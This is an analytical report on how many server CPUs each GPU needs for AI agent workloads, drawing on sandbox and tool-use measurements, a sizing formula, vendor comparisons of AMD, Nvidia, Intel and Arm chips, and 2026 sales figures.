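Chang and colleagues, from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, Alibaba and ByteDance, found that work outside the language model took the most time, or tied for the most, in five of their ten applications. That work doesn't always run on a CPU. In an application that carries out machine-learning research, experiments took 90% of the time and ran in sandboxes with their own GPUs. An agent that trains other models all day could lower the CPU-to-GPU ratio. For an agent that operates a desktop computer, the sandbox took more than 70% of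 the time, and that work suits a CPU.

The same team gave Claude Code six kinds of request. The model took up to 90% of the time on questions about films, business data and databases, while tools took up to 84% on data conversion, Wikipedia and maps. Because the split varies this much by request, an operator can find the CPU share of Claude Code's time only by measuring it for its own users.

These are all controlled tests, and figures from commercial use are rarer. At Ant Group, the model typically took more than half the time in tasks where requests to the model ran one after another. In such tasks with at least 16 requests, the typical request took 6.5 seconds and the typical pause between requests took 5.1 seconds. The pauses include both running tools and waiting for users to answer questions, which took a median of 47 seconds, so the CPU's share of the time must be smaller than the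 pauses' share.

Of the companies whose staff wrote these studies, only Intel sells server CPUs to other companies. Intel staff co-wrote a study with some of the highest CPU shares (Raj and colleagues) and one with a fairly low share (Yuan and colleagues), so Intel's involvement doesn't explain all the variation in the results. The choice of workload seems to matter more, but Intel can influence that choice when it designs the experiment.

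### Busy cores

The share of time an agent spends waiting for tools is poor evidence of how many CPUs it needs. If an agent waits a minute for a test that uses one core of a 128-core CPU, the other 127 cores are free for other work during that minute. A web search may take as long and use almost no CPU.

Choi and colleagues, at Korea University and Microsoft Research Asia, measured time and CPU use. They ran the tools on a Microsoft cloud virtual machine with 24 virtual cores on an AMD EPYC chip, and called Google's Gemini 3 Flash over the internet.

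| Agent's job | Time in local tools | Average CPU use over the task |
|---|---|---|
| Answer questions from documents | 62% | 86% of one core |
| Write code | 39% | 22% of one core |
| Search the web | 10.5% | 14% of one core |

Only the document search kept a core busy for most of the task. The coding agent used 22% of one core on average, or a little more than half a core while its tools were running, which was 39% of the time. Web searches were among the longest tasks and used the least CPU.

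The averages in AgentCgroup are even lower, at 13% of one core with Haiku and 8% with GLM. Over an average task of six to eleven minutes, that is roughly 45 to 50 seconds of work for a single core. The agent uses this little CPU time even though it spends more than half of its time outside the model, which might suggest that it needs a CPU of its own.

Adiletta and colleagues, of Brown University, tested how much a better CPU would speed up an agent. They recorded a model's responses to 39 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a set of problems that an agent solves by typing commands. Then they replayed the responses on an Intel desktop CPU under different settings, so that the agent took the same steps every time. They simulated the GPU delays and subtracted them from the results. Giving one agent four cores instead of one made the typical task less than 5% faster, and eight cores gave no clear further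 gain.

Clock speed mattered slightly more. Raising it from 2.5 GHz to 5.5 GHz cut the median CPU-side time from about 12 seconds to a little over 10. If computing time shrinks in proportion to clock speed, a faster core could shorten only about three of the 12 seconds. Doubling the speed of the main memory changed the result by about 1%, and speeding up the shared cache also had a small effect. The researchers suspect that the caches inside each core are the bottleneck, but those run faster when the core does. Much of the remaining time was probably spent waiting for disks and networks, which the researchers didn't measure separately.

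Some agents do use many cores at once. Chang and colleagues picked ten Terminal-Bench tasks with especially heavy code execution and gave each sandbox between 8 and 96 cores. More cores shortened the time in the sandbox, until the model became the slower part. Compiling a large program splits well across cores, but agents mostly run terminal commands one after another. Brown's 39 tasks are probably closer to everyday use, though the workload of a company that builds large programs all day would be more like Chang's ten.

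Agents also take up server memory while they wait. Chang and colleagues studied one day of records from a commercial coding agent, covering 35,037 sessions. In the median session, the model and the tools were active only 20% of the time. The rest of the time, the agent was waiting for a person to approve a step or give a new instruction, or for some other result. Its sandbox stayed in memory throughout, sometimes overnight. An operator that runs out of memory may have to buy more servers, and therefore more CPUs, even though its existing cores are mostly idle. It could instead move waiting sessions to cheaper storage, which cut memory use by more than three quarters when the team tried it.

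### Many agents on one server

Low average CPU use doesn't rule out a shortage, because agents use CPUs in bursts and the bursts can coincide. Raj and colleagues ran 64 and then 128 coding tasks at once on a 64-core Xeon machine and a 72-core Grace machine. With 128 tasks, commands took 53% longer on the Xeon and 94% longer on Grace, because processes outnumbered cores. The model slowed down by only 18% on the Xeon machine and 6% on the Grace machine. At this load the CPU was the bottleneck, and the more expensive GPU had to wait for it.

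Choi and colleagues saw the same with only some jobs. They raised the number of requests from 0.5 to 6 per second. Answering questions from documents then took 10 to 13 times as long, because the document searches competed for the same 24 cores. Web searches took at most 1.5 times as long. One set of coding problems ran at less than half its earlier speed for lack of CPU, another didn't slow down, and a third took 6.4 times as long, mainly because the disk couldn't keep up. More CPUs would have helped with only some of these delays.

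They also found that extra CPU cores help more when the model is fast. With eight cores for the tools instead of two, coding tasks finished in about half the time. When the researchers made the model three times slower, the same six extra cores sped the tasks up by only 9%. A slow model spreads the agents' commands out over time, so fewer of them need the cores at once. This direct measurement supports the arithmetic on faster GPUs, at least for agents that share a few cores.

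Operators can reduce collisions without buying more CPUs by limiting how much runs at once. Raj and colleagues served a stream of web questions on the Grace machine and limited it to 64 requests at a time, instead of the 256 allowed by the usual method of keeping the GPU full. At a high load, the machine finished 1.7 times as many requests with the lower limit. Choi and colleagues limited the number of tools running at once to the number of cores, which made document questions three times as fast. But the same rule made coding tasks nearly three times slower, because short commands queued behind long ones that were hardly using the CPU. This kind of limit works for agents that keep their cores busy, unlike most coding agents.

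*Architectural Implications of Agentic AI Workflows* (2026), by researchers at Microsoft Azure and the University of Texas at Austin, combines records from Azure with tests of open-source agents. It is the study closest to a large cloud provider's daily operation. According to Swain (2026), in *Agentic AI could force a rethink of enterprise AI server design*, one job in the tests led to 580 model calls and 552 tool calls, so the work passed between GPU and CPU hundreds of times. CPU use stayed low for long periods and then rose sharply when tools ran. Some GPUs were at their limit while others were idle.

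Such bursts make it hard to choose a fixed number of CPUs for each GPU server. If the operator buys enough for the peaks, most of the cores are idle most of the time, and if it buys for the average, agents have to wait during bursts. A large pool of CPU servers can work with fewer cores per agent than a single server can, because a thousand agents that start at different times will rarely all run their tests in the same second. Reinforcement learning benefits less from pooling, since a training round starts thousands of attempts together.

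Some operators already have very large CPU pools. Adiletta and colleagues mention SwarmX, a system that assigns agents' work to machines, which its developers tested on nearly a million CPU cores and 1,000 GPUs. That is equivalent to about eight 128-core CPUs per GPU, far above the one-to-one ratio Su described. But this figure includes every core in the system, and the agents may have used only a small part of them.

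The Azure and Texas researchers built a system, Agora, that runs other jobs on the CPUs whenever the agents leave them idle. It needs a supply of jobs that can wait, which a big cloud company has but a small one may not.

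## How to work out how many CPUs each GPU needs

An operator can estimate how many CPUs each GPU needs by dividing the number of CPU cores that agents keep busy per GPU by the number of usable cores on each CPU. Plausible inputs give results from less than one CPU per ten GPUs to more than one CPU per GPU. The range is wide mainly because agents differ greatly in how much CPU time they use, and because some CPUs have three times as many cores as others.

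### The formula

CPUs per GPU = (S × f × k) ÷ (C × u)

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| S | Agent sessions that one GPU serves at the same time | 100 |
| f | Share of a session's time that goes to CPU work | 0.4 |
| k | Cores a session uses during that work | 2 |
| C | Cores per CPU | 128 |
| u | Share of the cores that the operator keeps busy | 0.5 |

The values in this example are illustrative, not measured. Of the 100 agent sessions that one GPU serves, 40 are doing CPU work at any moment on two cores each, which keeps 80 cores busy. The operator leaves half of each CPU free for bursts, so it can count on 64 cores from a 128-core chip. Dividing 80 by 64 gives 1.25 CPUs per GPU, which is above parity. With 256-core chips, the same work needs 0.63 CPUs per GPU, or about one CPU for every 1.6 GPUs.

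S excludes sessions that are waiting for a person, and f excludes time spent waiting for an external website, unless the local CPU has work to do during that time. Head nodes add another 0.125 to 0.5 CPUs per GPU to the result.

Multiplying f by k gives the average number of cores a session uses, which is 0.8 in the example. Choi and colleagues measured this average for three kinds of agent. The table applies their figures to 100 sessions per GPU and 50% CPU utilization.

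| Agent's job | Cores used per session | CPUs per GPU, 128 cores | CPUs per GPU, 256 cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer questions from documents | 0.86 | 1.34 | 0.67 |
| Write code | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Search the web | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.11 |

The illustrative example therefore resembles an agent that searches documents all day. A coding agent needs about a quarter as many CPUs, and one GPU would have to serve around 290 coding sessions at once to need its own 128-core CPU.

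That is a lot of sessions for one GPU, because it has to keep its calculations on each session's prompt in memory. Park, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems*, compared the prompts of chatbots and agents at Ant Group. With the model they used, 25 GB of GPU memory had room for 176 chatbot requests but only 40 agent requests. In a separate test, they gave one Nvidia H100 32 active sessions, and it typically worked on 22 requests at a time while others queued. If those 32 sessions had been Choi's coding agents, the GPU would have needed 0.11 of a 128-core CPU, or about one CPU for every nine GPUs. Newer GPUs have more memory, so S will probably rise, unless developers use the extra room for larger models or longer prompts.

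### Intel's 86 to 120 cores per GPU

Nenni recommends far more, 86 to 120 CPU cores per GPU, and equates this with a CPU-to-GPU ratio of 1:1 to 1.4:1. Nenni doesn't say who drew up the guidance, but the Intel banner on the article suggests it is Intel's. Both ends of the range imply a CPU with about 86 cores, so if each CPU has more cores, the same guidance requires fewer CPUs per GPU.

| CPU | Cores | CPUs per GPU at 86 cores | CPUs per GPU at 120 cores |
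|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Vera | 88 | 0.98 | 1.36 |
| Intel Xeon 6980P | 128 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Arm AGI CPU | 136 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| AMD EPYC 9965 ("Turin") | 192 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| AMD EPYC 9996 ("Venice") | 256 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Intel Xeon 6+ | 288 | 0.30 | 0.42 |

With AMD's largest chip, Intel's one-to-one ratio becomes about one CPU for every two to three GPUs. With Intel's newest chip, the ratio of CPUs to GPUs is even lower, but that chip's 288 cores are a smaller type, which All About Circuits describes as suited to many light tasks. The table doesn't account for differences between cores.

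Almost all of the 86 to 120 cores are for agents. An Intel brochure gives a minimum of 8 to 12 cores per GPU for the host role alone. Eight GPUs would then need 64 to 96 cores, which fit on one large CPU, giving the old ratio of one CPU per eight GPUs. Intel's two figures imply that agents multiply the need for cores by about ten.

The number of CPU chips grows much more slowly than the number of cores, because each generation of chips does more work. AMD's *Agentic AI* (2026) reports tests from July in which the company ran the 192-core EPYC 9965 and the 256-core EPYC 9996 on the same jobs. The newer chip did 1.73 times as much work in a test of complete AI workflows, 1.59 times as much in document search, and 1.57 times as much in databases. An operator with one older chip per GPU could therefore do the same work with one newer chip for roughly every 1.6 GPUs.

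So the ratio of CPUs to GPUs rises only if CPU work per GPU grows faster than the work each CPU can do. If demand from the agents in the first example rises by half, from 80 busy cores to 120, while the operator moves from 128-core to 256-core chips, the ratio drops from 1.25 to 0.94. AMD would have supplied more computing power per GPU but fewer chips. Intel also plans to increase the number of cores per chip, with up to 256 in its Diamond Rapids chip, planned for 2027, according to TechRadar's *Diamonds, Crescents and Wildcats*.

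### Faster GPUs

Faster GPUs need more CPUs each. In the example, 60 sessions are waiting for the model and 40 are running tools. If a new GPU is twice as fast and still works on 60 sessions at once, it sends out tool calls twice as often, so 80 sessions are running tools at any moment. S rises to 140 and f to 0.57, and the operator needs 2.5 CPUs per GPU instead of 1.25. If the operator also switches to CPUs that each do 1.6 times as much work, it needs about 1.6 per GPU.

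This calculation assumes that enough users are waiting to fill the faster GPU and that its memory can hold 140 sessions. Nenni says small models also need more CPU capacity to keep the GPU occupied, because they generate answers quickly. An operator can instead buy slower GPUs. Raj and colleagues found that when tools take most of the time, a machine with a strong CPU and a weaker GPU can finish tasks as quickly as one with a stronger GPU. Each weaker GPU serves fewer sessions and needs fewer CPUs.

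### How many sandboxes fit on a core

Some of the best evidence on sandboxes comes from DeepSeek, the Chinese AI developer. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)*, describe the system that runs its agents' code during training and testing. About 90% of the sandboxes used, on average, no more than 5% of the CPU capacity they had requested. One unit of the system has about 30,000 cores and held about 380,000 sandboxes at its peak, nearly 13 per core. The average sandbox therefore can't have used more than about 8% of a core at that moment, which is what Zheng and colleagues measured for coding tasks with GLM. (Some of DeepSeek's peak load goes to rented cloud machines, so the true limit may be slightly higher.)

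At 13 sandboxes per core, 100 sessions need eight cores, or a sixteenth of a 128-core CPU. Agents that serve customers may need more cores. Some of DeepSeek's 380,000 sandboxes may have been idle, because they stay in place when its training jobs lose their GPUs to other work. A cloud company that runs untrusted code also needs stronger isolation between sandboxes, which it can get from microVMs, small virtual machines that each have their own operating system. DeepSeek has run up to 3,200 containers on one server, but only 800 microVMs. With about 190 cores per server, that is 17 containers or four microVMs per core. At four microVMs per core, 100 sessions would need a fifth of a 128-core CPU.

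An operator can need more CPUs to supply enough memory than to supply enough cores. Zheng and colleagues found that a coding sandbox needs about 185 MB most of the time and 2 to 4 GB for a second or two when a tool runs. If the operator reserves 4 GB for each of 100 sessions per GPU and has 1 TB of memory per CPU, it needs 0.4 CPUs per GPU, slightly more than the 0.34 that Choi's coding agents need for their computing. DeepSeek could run its 380,000 sandboxes with about 250 TB, or less than 0.7 GB each, because it lets them share files in memory and takes back memory they have stopped using.

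Suspending a sandbox whenever its agent calls the model would save both cores and memory. Park and colleagues, whose team includes staff of AMD, Amazon, Microsoft and Ant Group, calculated the cost of doing this at Amazon's prices. In their tests, sandbox CPUs were idle more than 80% of the time. Closing each sandbox after every tool call cut the cost of running it by 65%, but saving and restoring its contents so often made the total bill 4.9 times as high as leaving it open. If cloud companies find a cheap way to suspend sandboxes, they will need fewer servers for the same agents.

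Packing has limits, though, because the agents' bursts can coincide and cause delays. According to *TideSand* (2026), which describes a system for sharing servers among sandboxes, these delays can change an agent's score on a benchmark, so a developer that packs its training sandboxes too tightly may train on misleading results.

Agents slow each other down even when each has a core to itself. When Adiletta and colleagues ran eight agents on eight cores, the typical task took 13.4 seconds of CPU-side time, compared with 11.1 seconds for one agent on one core. The eight agents shared a cache and memory. An operator that raises u may therefore also raise f, and save fewer CPUs than the formula predicts.

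The SwarmX cluster has far more cores than any of these figures would require. *SwarmX* (2026) reports several million cores, not the nearly one million that Adiletta and colleagues reported. Even two million would equal about 16 CPUs per GPU, at 128 cores per CPU. At DeepSeek's density, those cores could hold about 25,000 sandboxes per GPU, so agents' tools probably use only a small part of them.

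### Tools that run on GPUs

An operator can also lower f by moving tools from CPUs to GPUs. DeepSeek already gives some sandboxes a GPU, for example when an agent needs to test GPU code it has written. Moving document search could save more CPU time, because it used about four times as much per session as coding in Choi's tests. *Ready Cohorts* (2026) examines how much of an agent's control work could move to the GPU, and cites other 2026 projects on retrieving documents with GPUs and sharing tokenization between CPUs and GPUs.

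Moving a tool from the CPU to the GPU lowers the number of CPUs needed per GPU in two ways, because the CPU has less to do and the GPU has less time for sessions. But the move makes sense only if GPU time is cheap enough. AMD argues for moving work from GPUs to CPUs instead, and tests its CPUs on vector search, a common method of finding documents, and on small language models that plan an agent's steps. If operators follow that advice, they will need more CPUs to handle work that now runs on GPUs.

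### Fast cores or many cores

The formula leaves out how fast each core is, and chipmakers disagree about how much that matters. Nvidia's Vera has 88 fast cores, while AMD's largest Venice has 256. Digital Trends reports that Nvidia's Vera team says the race to add cores has held back the speed of individual cores. It also says that building a CPU from several small chips, as its competitors do, leaves less room for a powerful core and adds delays between the chips.

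Nvidia's *Solving Agentic AI Fleet Challenges with NVIDIA Vera CPU* bases its case on records of 163,594 agent sessions, which it describes as long chains of steps with occasional bursts in which several tools or helper agents run side by side. Each step has to finish before the next can start, so a faster core shortens the whole chain, while more cores help only in the bursts. More than 97% of the sessions had a unique profile. Nvidia concludes that operators should buy one balanced CPU for everything, whereas Su had argued that different kinds of work need different CPUs.

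The sequential pattern is believable and fits Adiletta and colleagues' finding that extra cores barely help a single agent. But much of the chain is spent waiting for the model, and a faster CPU can't shorten that wait. Choi's coding agents use so little CPU time that a core 1.5 times as fast would shorten the task by at most about 7%. The gain would be larger for document search, which uses the CPU much more.

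The factor of 1.5 is Nvidia's own estimate of Vera's lead over Venice per core, on programs such as compilers and Python. Nvidia tested Vera in July 2026 but not Venice. It estimated Venice's score on each program from Venice's overall score on SPEC CPU 2026, a standard set of processor tests, and from measurements of AMD's previous generation. Even if the estimate is right, 88 Vera cores would do the work of 132 Venice cores, about half the 256 in AMD's largest chip.

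AMD compares whole racks instead, because power and cooling limit how many servers an operator can install. AMD's *Agentic AI Needs Rack-Scale CPU Performance* (June 2026) estimates that a 100-kilowatt rack of 192-core Turin chips does 2.37 times as much work as a rack of Vera chips, and a rack of Venice chips 3.30 times as much. The comparison covers six jobs, including databases and web serving. AMD argues that agents rely on many such services, and that demand for those services grows with the number of agents.

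AMD hadn't tested Vera either. AMD's *Performance Projections Methodology* (2026) explains that the company multiplied all its earlier results for Grace, Vera's predecessor, by 1.63, Vera's average gain over Grace in tests by the Linux site Phoronix. A single multiplier assumes that Vera improved equally at everything, so a poor result for Grace also lowers the projection for Vera. The multiplier may be too high, though, because Nvidia had tightly restricted which tests Phoronix could run, as HotHardware's *AMD Claims 256-Core Zen 6 EPYC CPU Smokes NVIDIA Vera* points out. The article also calls AMD's choice of tests selective.

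AMD also disputes Nvidia's lead per core. It estimates that Venice beats Vera by 27% per core in a 64-core version and by 11% in a 96-core version. These figures use an older edition of SPEC CPU and smaller Venice chips, so they don't directly contradict Nvidia's. AMD's rack argument and its per-core argument also depend on different products. The version with the 27% lead has a quarter as many cores as the one in the rack argument.

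Ian Finder, who heads Nvidia's data-center CPU business, has since moved somewhat closer to AMD's view. In Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says it's 'absurd' to assume it predicted the agentic moment*, Finder expects operators to put many sandboxes on each CPU so that it doesn't sit idle during model calls. When a CPU runs that many sandboxes, total throughput matters as much as the speed of one chain. Finder thinks Vera's memory bandwidth will be an advantage there. Tom's Hardware, which has tested both Vera and Venice, found that Venice had regained the lead in several benchmarks.

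Arm wants the industry to measure agents' work more directly, and it developed a method for doing so with support from Fujitsu, Meta and OpenAI. Tom's Hardware's *Arm claims AGI CPU delivers double the performance per rack* describes the method in detail. The tester records an agent's actions, replays them on different CPUs, and then checks whether a faster result on one part helps the agent finish its task. Arm ran seven such workloads on its AGI CPU and on AMD's 128-core EPYC 9755, a Turin chip.

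Arm's chip did better on five of the seven workloads, with an average lead of 20%. That average drops to 7% without the program that trains a simple language tool, on which Arm's chip led by 97%. On the two workloads that replay or run coding agents, it led by 9% and 13%. Arm's headline claim of twice the performance per rack comes from its estimate that an AMD server needs 1,700 watts and an Arm server 950 to 1,050, so more Arm servers fit in a rack. Arm assumed the AMD servers had twice as much memory. With equal memory per core, the advantage per rack falls from 1.99 times to about 1.81 times.

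Arm paid the research firm Signal65 to check the results. Signal65 watched the tests remotely and reproduced the calculations, but it didn't repeat the tests on its own hardware. Arm also compared its chip with AMD's previous generation. AMD's July tests included Venice and replayed recorded agent sessions, much as Arm proposes, but the competing chips came from Intel and Amazon. Neither company has yet published a comparison of their newest chips.

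Intel proposes counting how many agents a rack can serve within a given response time. Eibschitz Segal, in *Count the Work Done. Not Just the Cores*, cites an analysis of 739 Claude Code conversations in which CPU work and waiting rose from under 1% of the total time with one request to as much as 15% with 32. Most of the increase was queueing, and Eibschitz Segal is only partly right that a faster core can't remove it. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, with random arrivals and one core that is busy 80% of the time, a core that is 20% faster cuts the average wait by more than half.

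Adiletta and colleagues, who don't sell chips, found that a higher clock speed helps more on a busy machine. Raising it from 2.5 to 5.5 GHz sped up the typical task by 34% with eight agents running at once, compared with 15% for a single agent. Most of the gain came below 4.5 GHz, so this moderately supports Nvidia's position. ServeTheHome's *Building a Dense Agentic AI CPU Rack Today* recommends fitting as many fast cores as possible into each socket and rack, because few agents use a whole CPU and every additional socket needs its own share of boards, storage and network cards.

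Some of Nvidia's and AMD's marketing figures don't account for how agents behave, so they are little help in estimating how many agents a server can hold. Nvidia says a rack of 256 Vera CPUs can run more than 22,500 sandboxes, which is one per core. AMD counts each thread as one agent, and each core has two threads. DeepSeek, however, ran about 13 sandboxes per core. AMD's *The Agentic Era Runs on a CPU Foundation* also compares agents per watt on the assumption that a 256-core Venice runs at 400 watts, but the Venice in AMD's July tests ran at 600. At 600 watts, Venice has 2.2 times as many cores per watt as Vera, rather than the 3.3 times it has at 400.

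Su's ratio will depend partly on which design sells better. The agents in the first example need 160 installed cores per GPU, which is 1.8 Vera chips or 0.63 of the largest Venice. If a Vera core really does 1.5 times as much work, 1.2 Vera chips are enough, which is still about twice the number of Venice chips needed. Su's forecast of one CPU per GPU would therefore be easier to reach with Nvidia's CPUs than with AMD's.

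## What data-center operators have bought and installed so far

Operators bought far more server CPUs in 2026 than in 2025, but by most figures GPU sales appear to have grown even faster, so the purchases aren't evidence of a rising ratio of CPUs to GPUs. AMD's revenue from server CPUs more than doubled in the third quarter. Much of that growth came from more expensive chips and from customers who chose AMD over Intel.

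### AMD's server sales since May

On the May call, AMD reported that server CPU revenue had grown by more than 50% in the first quarter, and forecast growth of more than 70% for the second. In *AMD postQ*, Sharma (2026) of Visible Alpha, which compiles analysts' estimates, put the second-quarter result at 73%, or $3.9 billion. According to Kovar (2026), in *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*, Su said that server sales to cloud companies and to other businesses had both more than doubled in the third quarter.

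| Period | AMD's forecast for server CPU revenue | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2026 | | up more than 50% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | up more than 70% | up 73% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | up more than 80% (for the second half) | more than doubled |
| 2027, as of August | up more than 70% | |
| 2027, as of November | to double | |

The last forecast comes from Su's November call, which Asianet Newsable's *AMD Stock Surges After Hours As Q3 Sales Surge 45%* (2026) quotes.

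AMD has beaten two forecasts in a row. Demand may have surprised the company, or the company may set low targets. Supply also limits what AMD can sell, and it cited both improved supply and strong demand when it raised its outlook in August. Part of the acceleration could be older demand that AMD can only now meet.

Growth in purchases by cloud companies and by other businesses passed the same thresholds each quarter, first 50%, then 70%, then 100%. This is weak evidence against the view that agents explain the growth. Cloud companies and AI developers run most of the big GPU clusters, so under that view their purchases should have grown faster than those of banks, retailers and hospitals. They may have, because two growth rates above the same threshold can still differ widely. Some businesses also run agents on their own servers, so agents could have raised their purchases too. Su told analysts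 in November that cloud providers had added "significant EPYC capacity" for agents, but Kovar's account of the call gives no figure for it.

### More chips or more expensive chips

Su's ratio depends only on the number of chips, whereas revenue can grow even if that number doesn't. When Timothy Arcuri of UBS asked about this in May, Su said that first-quarter growth had come much more from volume than from price, partly because customers were also buying AMD's older Genoa chips. She expected volume to account for most of the growth in the second quarter and the rest of the year too, with higher prices helping to cover higher costs. Jean Hu, the finance chief, added that the average price was also rising because each new generation has more cores.

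By the third quarter, higher shipments explained only about half of AMD's revenue growth. Tom's Hardware's *Intel reclaims overall CPU market share for the first time since 2025* (2026), citing Mercury Research and Jon Peddie Research, reports that AMD and Intel together shipped 8.13 million x86 server CPUs in the quarter, about 20% more than a year earlier. AMD's share of those shipments rose from 27.8% to 35.5%, so it shipped about 2.9 million chips, up from 1.9 million, an increase of a little over 50%. Since its revenue at least doubled, its revenue per chip must have risen by 30% or more.

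These are estimates, and the research firms may define "server" differently from AMD, but a small difference in definition would not explain such a wide gap. A customer who moves from a 96-core chip to a 192-core chip pays more and gets more computing, so the gap doesn't mean that AMD raised its prices by 30%. That customer has also bought more CPU capacity for its agents without raising its CPU-to-GPU ratio.

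AMD's growth also overstates the market's growth, because AMD took share from Intel. If its unit share had stayed at 27.8%, AMD would have shipped about 2.3 million chips, so more than half of the additional million came from its gain in share.

### Racks that hold only CPUs

Until 2026, an operator that wanted more CPUs beside its GPUs usually bought ordinary servers. Chipmakers now offer complete CPU racks. AMD's is called Helion, while its GPU rack is called Helios. Helion holds up to 144 Venice processors with nearly 74,000 threads, according to Kovar. That is about 512 threads per chip, so the figure assumes the largest Venice, which has 256 cores. Nvidia's Vera rack has 400 TB of memory, and Arm has a liquid-cooled rack with 336 CPUs as well as its air-cooled one, according to TrendForce.

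| Rack | CPUs | Cores |
|---|---|---|
| AMD Helion | 144 | 36,864 |
| Nvidia Vera | 256 | 22,528 |
| Arm AGI CPU, liquid-cooled | 336 | 45,696 |

A full Helion rack has 44% fewer chips than Nvidia's rack and 64% more cores.

With such racks, an operator can change the CPU-to-GPU ratio without changing the GPU racks. Eight Helios racks contain 576 GPUs and 144 CPUs, a ratio of 1:4. Adding one Helion rack raises the ratio to 1:2, and adding three raises it to 1:1. If the operator's agents need fewer CPUs than expected, it can use the Helion racks for databases or websites and leave the GPUs as they are. TrendForce says Nvidia began selling Vera on its own in March 2026 because customers wanted this flexibility.

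Purchases of separate CPU racks are also harder to interpret. The CPUs inside a Helios rack clearly serve its GPUs, but a buyer can use a CPU rack for any kind of work, and the seller may not know which kind.

The racks are also too new to have had much effect on the 2026 sales figures. Su said in November that the first Helion systems would ship in the fourth quarter and that every major server maker planned to offer them. Wheatley (2026) writes in *AMD beats expectations as agentic AI sparks its data center revenue growth* that Meta was running its first Helion racks in October, but "Helion" is probably a mistake for Helios, which Meta was already using by then.

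Nvidia is further along, and listed 11 early partners for the standalone Vera, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave. CoreWeave was still in the planning stage in October. Gayton (2026) reports in *Nvidia and CoreWeave rethink agentic AI infrastructure* that the company will offer Vera capacity alongside its existing machines and already sells sandboxes for agents. Customers of such a cloud could rent CPUs and GPUs in any proportion, so the ratio would depend on their choices as well as CoreWeave's.

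Most companies can't install racks this dense. In *Business development in the agentic AI era puts CPUs first* (Anthony, 2026), David Schmidt of the server maker Dell said that business customers had planned for 15 to 20 kW per rack and often ran out of power before the rack was full. Nvidia's CPU rack needs several times that much power. Dell sells these customers single servers with the new EPYC chips, and they add CPUs a few at a time.

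### What the large orders contain

AMD has announced its largest orders in gigawatts of GPUs, without a separate CPU count. Meta agreed to install up to 6 gigawatts of Instinct GPUs over several generations. Anthropic will install up to 2 gigawatts in Helios racks and will begin installing the first gigawatt in the first half of 2027, according to AMD's August call.

Based on the rack design, Anthropic's 2-gigawatt order would include about 590,000 GPUs and 147,000 CPUs if Helios racks used all of that power. To have one CPU per GPU, Anthropic would have to buy or rent another 440,000 CPUs separately. The announcement gives no sign that it has, though it may well run its agents on CPUs in Amazon's or Google's data centers. AMD (2026) also names Microsoft as a Helios buyer in its results for the quarter, again without giving a CPU count.

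Su said in November that OpenAI chose AMD's Turin chips as the host CPUs for its first custom accelerators. These CPUs are for head nodes, which would need them even without AI agents. Kovar doesn't say how many chips are in this order either.

Haas reported that Amazon plans to run agents on tens of millions of Graviton5 cores, which is closer to what Su described. TrendForce lists 192 cores per Graviton5, so 10 million cores would take about 52,000 chips, and 30 million would take about 156,000. The larger figure is slightly more than the total number of head nodes in Anthropic's order, but Haas didn't say how many accelerators the CPUs will serve.

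Most of this information comes from announcements by the companies that sell the chips. None of the announcements gives the CPU-to-GPU ratio of an operator's whole fleet, which only the operator could work out. Operators have little reason to publish the ratio, since it would show competitors and suppliers how they run their models.

### CPU and GPU sales side by side

The remaining way to test the forecast is to compare growth in sales of CPUs for AI with growth in sales of GPUs. If CPU sales grow faster, the ratio of CPUs to GPUs in new installations rises. But the available figures mix revenue with unit sales, and CPUs for AI with CPUs for other uses.

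| Measure | CPUs | GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| AMD revenue, second quarter of 2026 | up 73% | up 209% |
| AMD revenue, third quarter of 2026 | up more than 100% | up less than 97% |
| AMD revenue forecast for 2027 | up 100% | up more than 100% |
| Nvidia revenue forecast for fiscal 2028 | up more than 100% | up about 75% (all products) |
| Industry, third quarter of 2026 | x86 server chips shipped up 20% | Nvidia data-center revenue up 110% |

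AMD's second-quarter GPU growth looks stronger than it otherwise would because it is measured against a weak quarter a year earlier. In that quarter, American export controls reduced sales of AMD's MI308 GPU to China and led to an $800 million charge.

AMD reported that its data-center revenue rose by 97% in the third quarter and that its server CPU revenue more than doubled, so revenue from the rest of the division, including GPUs, grew by less than 97%. AMD's CPU revenue therefore grew faster than its GPU revenue that quarter. This is the best support for Su's forecast in AMD's results, but Helios shipments were due to rise sharply the next quarter, and customers may have delayed GPU orders until the new rack was available in volume.

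AMD expects the order to reverse. According to The Indian Express' *AMD forecast eases AI spending fears as data-center sales surge* (2026), the company forecast revenue growth of more than 80% in 2027, with data-center chips making up 80% of sales. That implies at least $75 billion in data-center revenue, up from roughly $33 billion in 2026 if its other businesses hold steady in the fourth quarter. Since data-center revenue would more than double while server CPUs only doubled, GPUs would have to grow faster.

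Nvidia, by contrast, expects its CPU revenue to grow faster than its total revenue. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, expects CPU revenue to more than double in the fiscal year that begins in early 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). NDTV Profit's *'Momentum Is Real'* puts forecast growth in total revenue at about 75%. But Nvidia had hardly sold CPUs on their own before 2026, and a small business can double easily. Some of its CPU revenue also comes from the Vera chips inside its GPU racks, which have one CPU for every two GPUs however many racks Nvidia sells.

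The two forecasts are compatible. AMD is a large CPU maker with a fast-growing GPU business, and Nvidia is a large GPU maker with a fast-growing CPU business, so each expects its smaller product to grow faster. Neither forecast is much evidence of the CPU-to-GPU ratio across the industry.

Unit sales would be better evidence than revenue, but few figures are available for GPUs. Sharma puts AMD's second-quarter sales at 159,000 data-center GPUs and the average price of its server CPUs at $1,547, which implies sales of about 2.5 million CPUs, or about 16 for every GPU. Most of those CPUs went into servers with no GPUs or with another company's accelerators, so a supplier's sales don't show the ratio of CPUs to GPUs at a customer's site.

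Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3* (2026) estimates that $20 billion in sales of Nvidia's new platform would mean 91,700 to 143,100 Vera CPUs and 183,500 to 286,100 Rubin GPUs, at $5 million to $7.8 million per NVL72 rack. The 1:2 ratio of CPUs to GPUs follows from the estimate's assumption that all the sales are NVL72 racks. The ratio would be higher if many customers also bought standalone Vera chips.

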